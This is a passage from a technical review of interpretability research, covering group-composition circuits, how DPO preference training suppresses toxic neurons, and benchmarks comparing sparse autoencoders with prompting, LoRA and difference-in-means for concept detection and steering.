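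$$f(c \mid a,b) = -\sum_{u,v \in B} u^\top \rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\,v \;\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[p^\top(u-v)\big].$$

If the five points have length 1, each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/4 with any other. When $c = ab$, the matrix in the middle is the identity. The terms with $u = v$ vanish because their ReLU is zero, and every other term is positive or zero. When $c$ is wrong, the matrix maps at least one point $v$ to a point $u$ with $p^\top u > p^\top v$, provided these values differ for all five points. The term for that pair has a dot product of 1 and subtracts from the score, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

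This also solves the puzzle about the two four-dimensional representations. The smallest suitable set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for its product with the sign, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Across all the representations of $S_5$, the size of the smallest set, unlike dimension, predicts how often networks learn each one.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanation by turning it into a proof about each network. Their program builds an ideal network that follows the formula exactly and calculates the margin by which its correct logit exceeds the others. It then finds an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must be right. For 45 of their 100 $S_5$ networks, the program proved an accuracy of at least 95%. It took 0.75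 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

The same method gave a bound of 0% for every network when Wu and colleagues used the coset explanation, and they could get no useful bound from the matrix account either. A bound of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because the conversion into a proof may be too pessimistic. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew could not fit the coset account, and the results went in the same direction. Passing these interventions was therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although they could have exposed a wrong explanation. The new account doesn't fully describe 45 of the 100 networks, in which some pairs of vectors had no neuron or $p$ was not the same throughout, although these networks too had the properties that the earlier papers reported.

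Work from 2026 has moved from what trained networks compute to how they learn to compute it. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that each neuron in a two-layer network almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate. For groups in which the order of combining elements doesn't matter, such as clock arithmetic, they also proved that a neuron settles on whichever representation is strongest in it at the start, and that random starting weights give each nontrivial representation an equal chance. This would explain why networks trained from different random seeds learn different representations. The proofs assume neurons that square their input and training on the complete table of products, whereas Chughtai and colleagues used ReLU and held some products back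 for testing. For groups in general, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers still find out only after training which representations a network has learned.

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues recovered part of strong universality in *Sequential Group Composition* (ICML 2026). They proved that two-layer networks with polynomial activations and very small starting weights, when trained to compute products of $k$ elements, learn representations one at a time in a predictable order. With the usual encoding of the inputs, a real representation of dimension $n$ has a priority proportional to $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. A four-dimensional representation thus has half the priority of the one-dimensional sign representation when $k = 2$, but only a sixteenth when $k = 5$. The preference for low dimensions is weak for products of two elements, which may be why Chughtai and colleagues saw only a loose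 trend. The formula gives $S_5$'s two four-dimensional representations the same priority, so the number of vectors in each set remains the better explanation for that case.

Cosets also appear in networks that track much longer products. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained transformers on sequences of 100 elements. On the 12 even permutations of four items, one model identified the right coset, a block of four permutations, 99.96% of the time at later positions, but the exact permutation only 24.98% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing within the coset. The model only partly solved its task, which differs from the one Stander and colleagues studied, so the result doesn't show that cosets fully explain their small networks.

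### How preference training reduces toxic language

The second revision concerns language models, where no exact mathematical description of the task is available to check an explanation against. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log s\big(\beta \log P - \beta \log N\big),$$

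where $s$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. $P$ is the probability that the model now gives the preferred answer divided by the probability it gave before training, and $N$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. Both ratios start at 1, and the loss falls as $P$ grows relative to $N$.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what alignment training changes inside GPT2-medium and Llama2-7b. They first trained a linear probe to separate toxic comments from harmless ones, using the average of the last layer's residual stream over each comment. The data consisted of 561,808 labeled comments, and the GPT2 probe correctly classified 94% of those held out for validation.

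They then looked for the parts of the model that write in the probe's direction. An MLP layer's output is a sum

$$\sum_i m_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is a fixed vector stored in the weights for neuron $i$, and $m_i$ is the neuron's activation on the current input. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 vectors that pointed most nearly in the same direction as the probe. Many of these vectors raised the logits of swear words or insults. In GPT2, subtracting a multiple of just one of them from the last layer's residual stream lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

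The DPO training used 24,576 pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. It lowered GPT2's toxicity score to 0.208, with little change in its general language quality. Yet the weights hardly changed. Each set had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the toxic vectors were still there.

The activations had changed more visibly. In GPT2, small changes across many layers shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less. Llama2's MLP layers have gates that multiply each neuron's activation, and after DPO these gates shut off the toxic vectors. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the capability for toxic language rather than removing it, and they showed that the change was reversible.

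A fall in the toxic neurons' activations does not show how much of the improvement it causes. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) measured that contribution directly. Lee was a co-author, and the paper later appeared at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. In four models, the researchers selected the 256 neurons most closely aligned with a toxicity probe. They set those neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. If the toxic neurons were the main cause, toxicity should have fallen almost as far as it does under DPO.

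| Model | Original toxicity | 256 toxic neurons changed | Four larger groups changed | DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

In GPT-2 Medium, the 256 neurons lowered the score by 0.080 and DPO lowered it by 0.335, so the neurons accounted for about 24% of the effect. Their share was 16.5% in Mistral, about 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. When the selection was limited to neurons whose vectors clearly promote toxic words, the share was between 0.4% and 20%. GPT-2 Medium, one of the two models in the original study, fits the original explanation best, but even there most of the effect comes from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues did not retest Llama2-7b, the other model in that study. They too found that DPO barely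 changed the stored vectors, so their results revise the account of which neurons matter but not the claim of a bypass.

The rest of the effect is spread across the MLP layers. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more, for a small net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether their vectors pointed toward or away from toxicity and whether their activations had been positive or negative. Among these neurons, those pointing toward toxicity became less active and those pointing away became more active. Changing all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma.

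That match is weaker support than it appears, because the four groups contain roughly half of all the MLP neurons, chosen because they had moved in the helpful direction, and leave out those that had moved the other way. In a stronger test, Yang and colleagues used no activations from the DPO-trained models and instead adjusted neurons according to how their vectors lined up with the probe. Using the same setting for all four models, they matched DPO's toxicity score in Llama and beat it in the other three. However, the edited models reproduced the wording of Wikipedia text less accurately than the DPO-trained ones, with overlap scores of 0.183 against 0.195 in GPT-2 and 0.196 against 0.221 in Llama.

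## Benchmarks: sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could check their explanation of a small network against an exact description of its task. Researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary item by item because nobody has a comparable list of the concepts inside a language model. They can build artificial cases, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a synthetic model whose activations combine about 16,000 known features. For real models, researchers have often relied on reconstruction error, which is only a proxy. Suppose a model has one direction for Paris and another for museums, and many texts mention both. An SAE could use a single latent for "museums in Paris" and reconstruct those activations well, although the latent matches neither of the model's concepts.

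*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) proposes testing whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) improve results on some difficult practical task, as they should if they really find a model's concepts. Several ICML 2025 papers ran this kind of test, comparing SAEs with much simpler methods.

### AxBench: detecting and steering 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well methods detect a concept in a text and steer a model toward it. They used layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, and SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the written descriptions of the SAE's latents, so the SAE always had a latent that was supposed to match the concept, which should have helped it.

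The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 examples. Half were responses that GPT-4o-mini had written to include the concept, and half were ordinary responses from the Gemma model. The simplest method, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation of the second group from that of the first:

$$w = \operatorname{mean}(h^+) - \operatorname{mean}(h^-).$$

The dot product of $w$ with a new activation gives a detection score, and $w$ also serves as the steering direction.

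ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one vector $w$ for both tasks at once. It gives each token the detection score $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_i^\top w)$. During training it also changes every activation to

$$h_i' = h_i + \bar a\,w,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of the $k$ highest detection scores in the text. Training adjusts $w$ so that the altered model gives a high probability to the responses containing the concept, with a penalty on detection scores outside the top $k$.

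Two of the methods compared, prompting and LoRA, came from outside interpretability. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model uses $W + BA$. If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000, $B$ could be 1,000 by 8 and $A$ 8 by 1,000, which leaves 16,000 numbers to train instead of a million.

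The detection metric was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The test texts included hard cases that used a related word in a different sense. For the concept of riverbanks, such a text might discuss a bank loan.

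For steering, a language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it addressed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give

$$\frac{3}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac11} = 1.5,$$

and any rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. A response full of the concept gets nothing if it ignores the instruction. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths, picked the best on five instructions and scored it on five others.

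| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent selected with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

These scores are averages over the four layers. A method would match the SAE's average of 0.165 if 11% of its responses scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0. Difference-in-means had a modest lead over the SAE in steering, doing better on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half. ReFT-r1 did better than the SAE on 81.8%.

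The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but one of the worst at steering toward them, so the two abilities are separate. Park, Choe and Veitch's theorem also distinguishes the vector used to detect a concept from the one used to change it, though only at the last layer. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, about as high as the SAE with a selected latent, so a method could do well on these texts by picking up vocabulary.

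Prompting had a bigger lead in the larger model. It scored about 0.7 in Gemma-2-2B, where ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at layer 10, and about 1.07 in Gemma-2-9B. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. That may be true when judging what an SAE has learned, but someone who only wants a response about baseball has no reason to avoid prompting.

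### Probing with little or bad data

Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing as a task they thought would suit SAEs. If a latent stands for a concept, a probe built on a few latents should need fewer examples and be more robust than one built on thousands of raw activation values. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. Most experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

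Each SAE probe took the SAE latents for the last token, kept the 16 or 128 whose averages differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines applied five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, to the raw activations.

The comparison simulates a practitioner who tries every available method on each dataset, keeps the one with the best validation score and reports its score on separate test data. The researchers ran this once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes added. Adding methods can lower the test score, because a method that does best on the validation data by chance may do worse on the test data. With plentiful, balanced data, the simulated practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

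The results for SAEs were no better when the training data were poor, although SAEs had more to offer there in theory. Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training set to as few as two examples and, separately, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average at any setting. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because this makes validation scores unreliable, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse.

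In a fourth test, the new texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, and logistic regression usually performed better than the SAE probes. One SAE latent could identify English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent's description was "mentions of living rooms", but it detected only the English phrase and did not respond to the French one at all.

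An earlier report by Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use every token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this. SAE probes that took each latent's highest value over the text beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes on the last token alone. When the baselines could also use every token, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%, which means much of the apparent advantage came from limiting the baselines to the last token.

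A negative result in probing doesn't prove that a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true concepts might give only a small advantage over ordinary probes. A linear probe can already find any direction in the activations, so a list of good directions can at most reduce the amount of training data the probe needs.

### Proxy metrics and causal variables

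Better SAEs might still close these gaps, provided that developers can tell which ones are better. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds on eight measures, including how well they separate concepts and how useful they are for removing knowledge from a model. Improvements on the usual proxies did not reliably lead to better practical performance. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, were slightly worse on the existing proxies but much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew as the SAEs got larger. Kantamneni and colleagues found that newer SAE designs did slightly better at probing than older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

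*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods on a task closer to mechanistic interpretability's own aims, locating causal variables. A causal variable is an intermediate quantity in a computation, such as the carried 1 when a model adds 17 and 25. To test whether a method has located one, researchers change the proposed feature and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses supervision to learn where a given variable is. SAE features did no better than individual neurons, the raw coordinates of the activation.

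This result counts more against SAEs than a poor steering score does, because the main reason for training an SAE is to separate concepts that neurons mix together. But it covers only the variables the researchers specified, on four tasks and five models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a later competition using the same benchmark, in which methods with nonlinear components located causal variables substantially better. So some variables may not lie along single directions, which would limit difference-in-means as much as SAEs.

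### Were the wrong latents to blame?

Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results at least partly to bad labels. They took their concepts from automatic labels on the website Neuronpedia, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989 but had the automatic description "names of researchers and scientific authors".

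Much of the sparse autoencoders' failure in detection comes from the labels on their latents. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and selected the latent that best separated the 144 training examples, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157, so a latent that responds to the right texts may still be the wrong one to steer with.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that mainly respond to patterns in the input from latents that mainly influence what the model writes next, and finds that few do both. It identifies the second kind with an output score. To compute the score, the researchers apply the model's final step directly to the latent's direction and list the 20 tokens it most favors. They then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the latent strongly and measure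 how far the most favored of those tokens rises in the model's predictions. One latent for "primary" had an output score near zero, and strong steering with it produced the word "school" over and over. A latent for "hair" scored 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

They then returned to AxBench's concepts in Gemma-2-9B and dropped latents with low output scores. The baselines in the table are AxBench's original figures.

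| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---:|---:|
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but the filter accounts for only part of it. At layer 31, three quarters of the rise had already appeared in the rerun without a filter, which they suggest may be due to different instructions or an unstable judge. The filtered averages also cover only the concepts whose latents passed, while the baselines were scored on all concepts. Scores at layer 20 nearly doubled from the rerun, so the filter does seem to find latents that steer well, but it doesn't help with a concept whose latent fails the test.

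Jørgensen and Hansen also replaced the labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in the rest. They required at least 50 posts per tag and a minimum output score, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA, but they did not match prompting overall.

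This reply is good evidence that labels and selection matter. As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents, using the latents' Neuronpedia labels, and got results close to AxBench's, so their different set-up alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The selected latents came close to prompting on the rating for including the concept. They also steered better than random latents when both kept their old labels. The output score added little, which differs from what Arad and colleagues found.

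It answers AxBench's main claim less fully. AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether each method can produce it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with thousands of latents and keep the concepts that fit best. Their topics were also easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. LoRA and difference-in-means might also have improved, but Jørgensen and Hansen took both scores from AxBench instead of training the methods on the new topics. Difference-in-means could have used the same tagged posts, and without that comparison, it is unclear what the SAE adds once someone has collected the labels.

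Jørgensen and Hansen's layers, 17 and 32, also differ from AxBench's. Their tuning differs less from AxBench's than they suggest. Wu and colleagues report choosing the steering strength separately for every concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all latents. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more instructions to choose the strength, 20 per latent. They could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its SAEs, so the result may depend on the model or on the SAE collection.

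AxBench's LoRA score may be an easy baseline to beat. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for a LoRA on AxBench's concepts in Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.64 in the original paper. It tried four learning rates for each concept and selected them by steering score. Gemma-2-2B is smaller than the model in the reply, but the result shows how much a baseline can depend on tuning.

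The judge is another source of error. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model toward Spain, it produced a code example with a comment in Spanish, which the judge scored 0 on whether it included the concept. Such mistakes affect every method, though perhaps not equally.

### Newer steering results

Other methods have since scored higher than prompting on AxBench. *Steer Like the LLM* (ICML 2026) trains an intervention to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, with a strength that varies from token to token. The intervention, which does not use an SAE, beat prompting at layer 20 of both Gemma models, although the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant.

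In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how steering affects the rest of a model's behavior, comparing 23 methods on 11 side effects, including losses in mathematics, general knowledge and safety. No activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage. For English instructions in Gemma-2-9B, the SAE raised the AxBench-style score by 0.079 over the unsteered model. Difference-in-means raised it by 0.346, LoRA by 0.690 and prompting by 1.028.

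These figures confirm AxBench's ranking but don't test the replies to it, because Yang and colleagues kept Neuronpedia's labels and used one strength per method for all concepts. A single strength may work poorly for SAEs, since *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that latents need different strengths to produce the same effect. It also found that the positions of neighboring directions in the dictionary partly predict the strength each latent needs, though less well in deep layers. Choosing which latents to steer also remains an open problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the latents most strongly correlated with a behavior is not the best way to steer it.

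### Finding concepts that nobody specified

AxBench, the probing study and MIB all test methods on concepts that researchers have already named. Difference-in-means requires a named concept because it needs examples with and without that concept. An SAE is trained without labels, so researchers can also use it to look for concepts they had not thought of.

Two other ICML 2025 papers use SAEs in this way. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams et al.) trains SAEs on ESM-2, a model of protein sequences. It fits linear probes to the latents and recovers known sequence features behind properties such as stability at high temperatures. It also uses predictive latents with no known function to form hypotheses about biology. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits for Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko et al.) studies how a language model picks up a task from a few examples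 in its prompt. It finds latents that detect the task in the examples and others that make the model carry it out, even when the prompt contains no examples.

Steering and probing scores are relevant to how researchers check a latent after finding it, since the protein study relied on probes and the in-context learning study on interventions. But the scores don't measure how often an SAE suggests something true and new. A dictionary whose latents mostly steer badly could still be valuable if a few of them revealed an unknown mechanism, and AxBench's average would not show this.

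Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small test of whether sparse autoencoder latents could help them discover problems in datasets. In CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, they noticed a latent that repeatedly responded to sentences that looked ungrammatical but were labeled grammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. In a dataset of human and AI writing, another latent responded mostly to punctuation. This led the researchers to find that the AI texts more often ended with a period and the human texts with a space, which gave an accidental clue to who wrote them.

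Logistic regression could expose both problems. Its disagreements with the CoLA labels also pointed to bad labels, and when the researchers ran the other classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most to punctuation. The single SAE latent was still considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabeled CoLA sentences. An SAE also has the advantage of dividing the activations into many latents that a researcher can inspect separately, whereas a probe gives one direction per dataset.

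The same study shows how using latents for discovery can mislead. A latent for strings of numbers, often in mathematical notation, could partly identify headlines from Barack Obama's presidency, with an AUROC of 0.782. People can tell that this is not a finding about politics because they understand the headlines. A biologist who finds an equally predictive latent in a protein model has no similar intuition for judging it.

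In the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. They want interpretability methods compared with prompting and fine-tuning as well as with each other, and cite AxBench and MIB as progress. They also defend exploratory work that has no immediate use. By their standard, a protein latent of unknown function is a concrete proposal that still needs testing, for instance with a laboratory experiment that alters the part of the protein where the latent activates.
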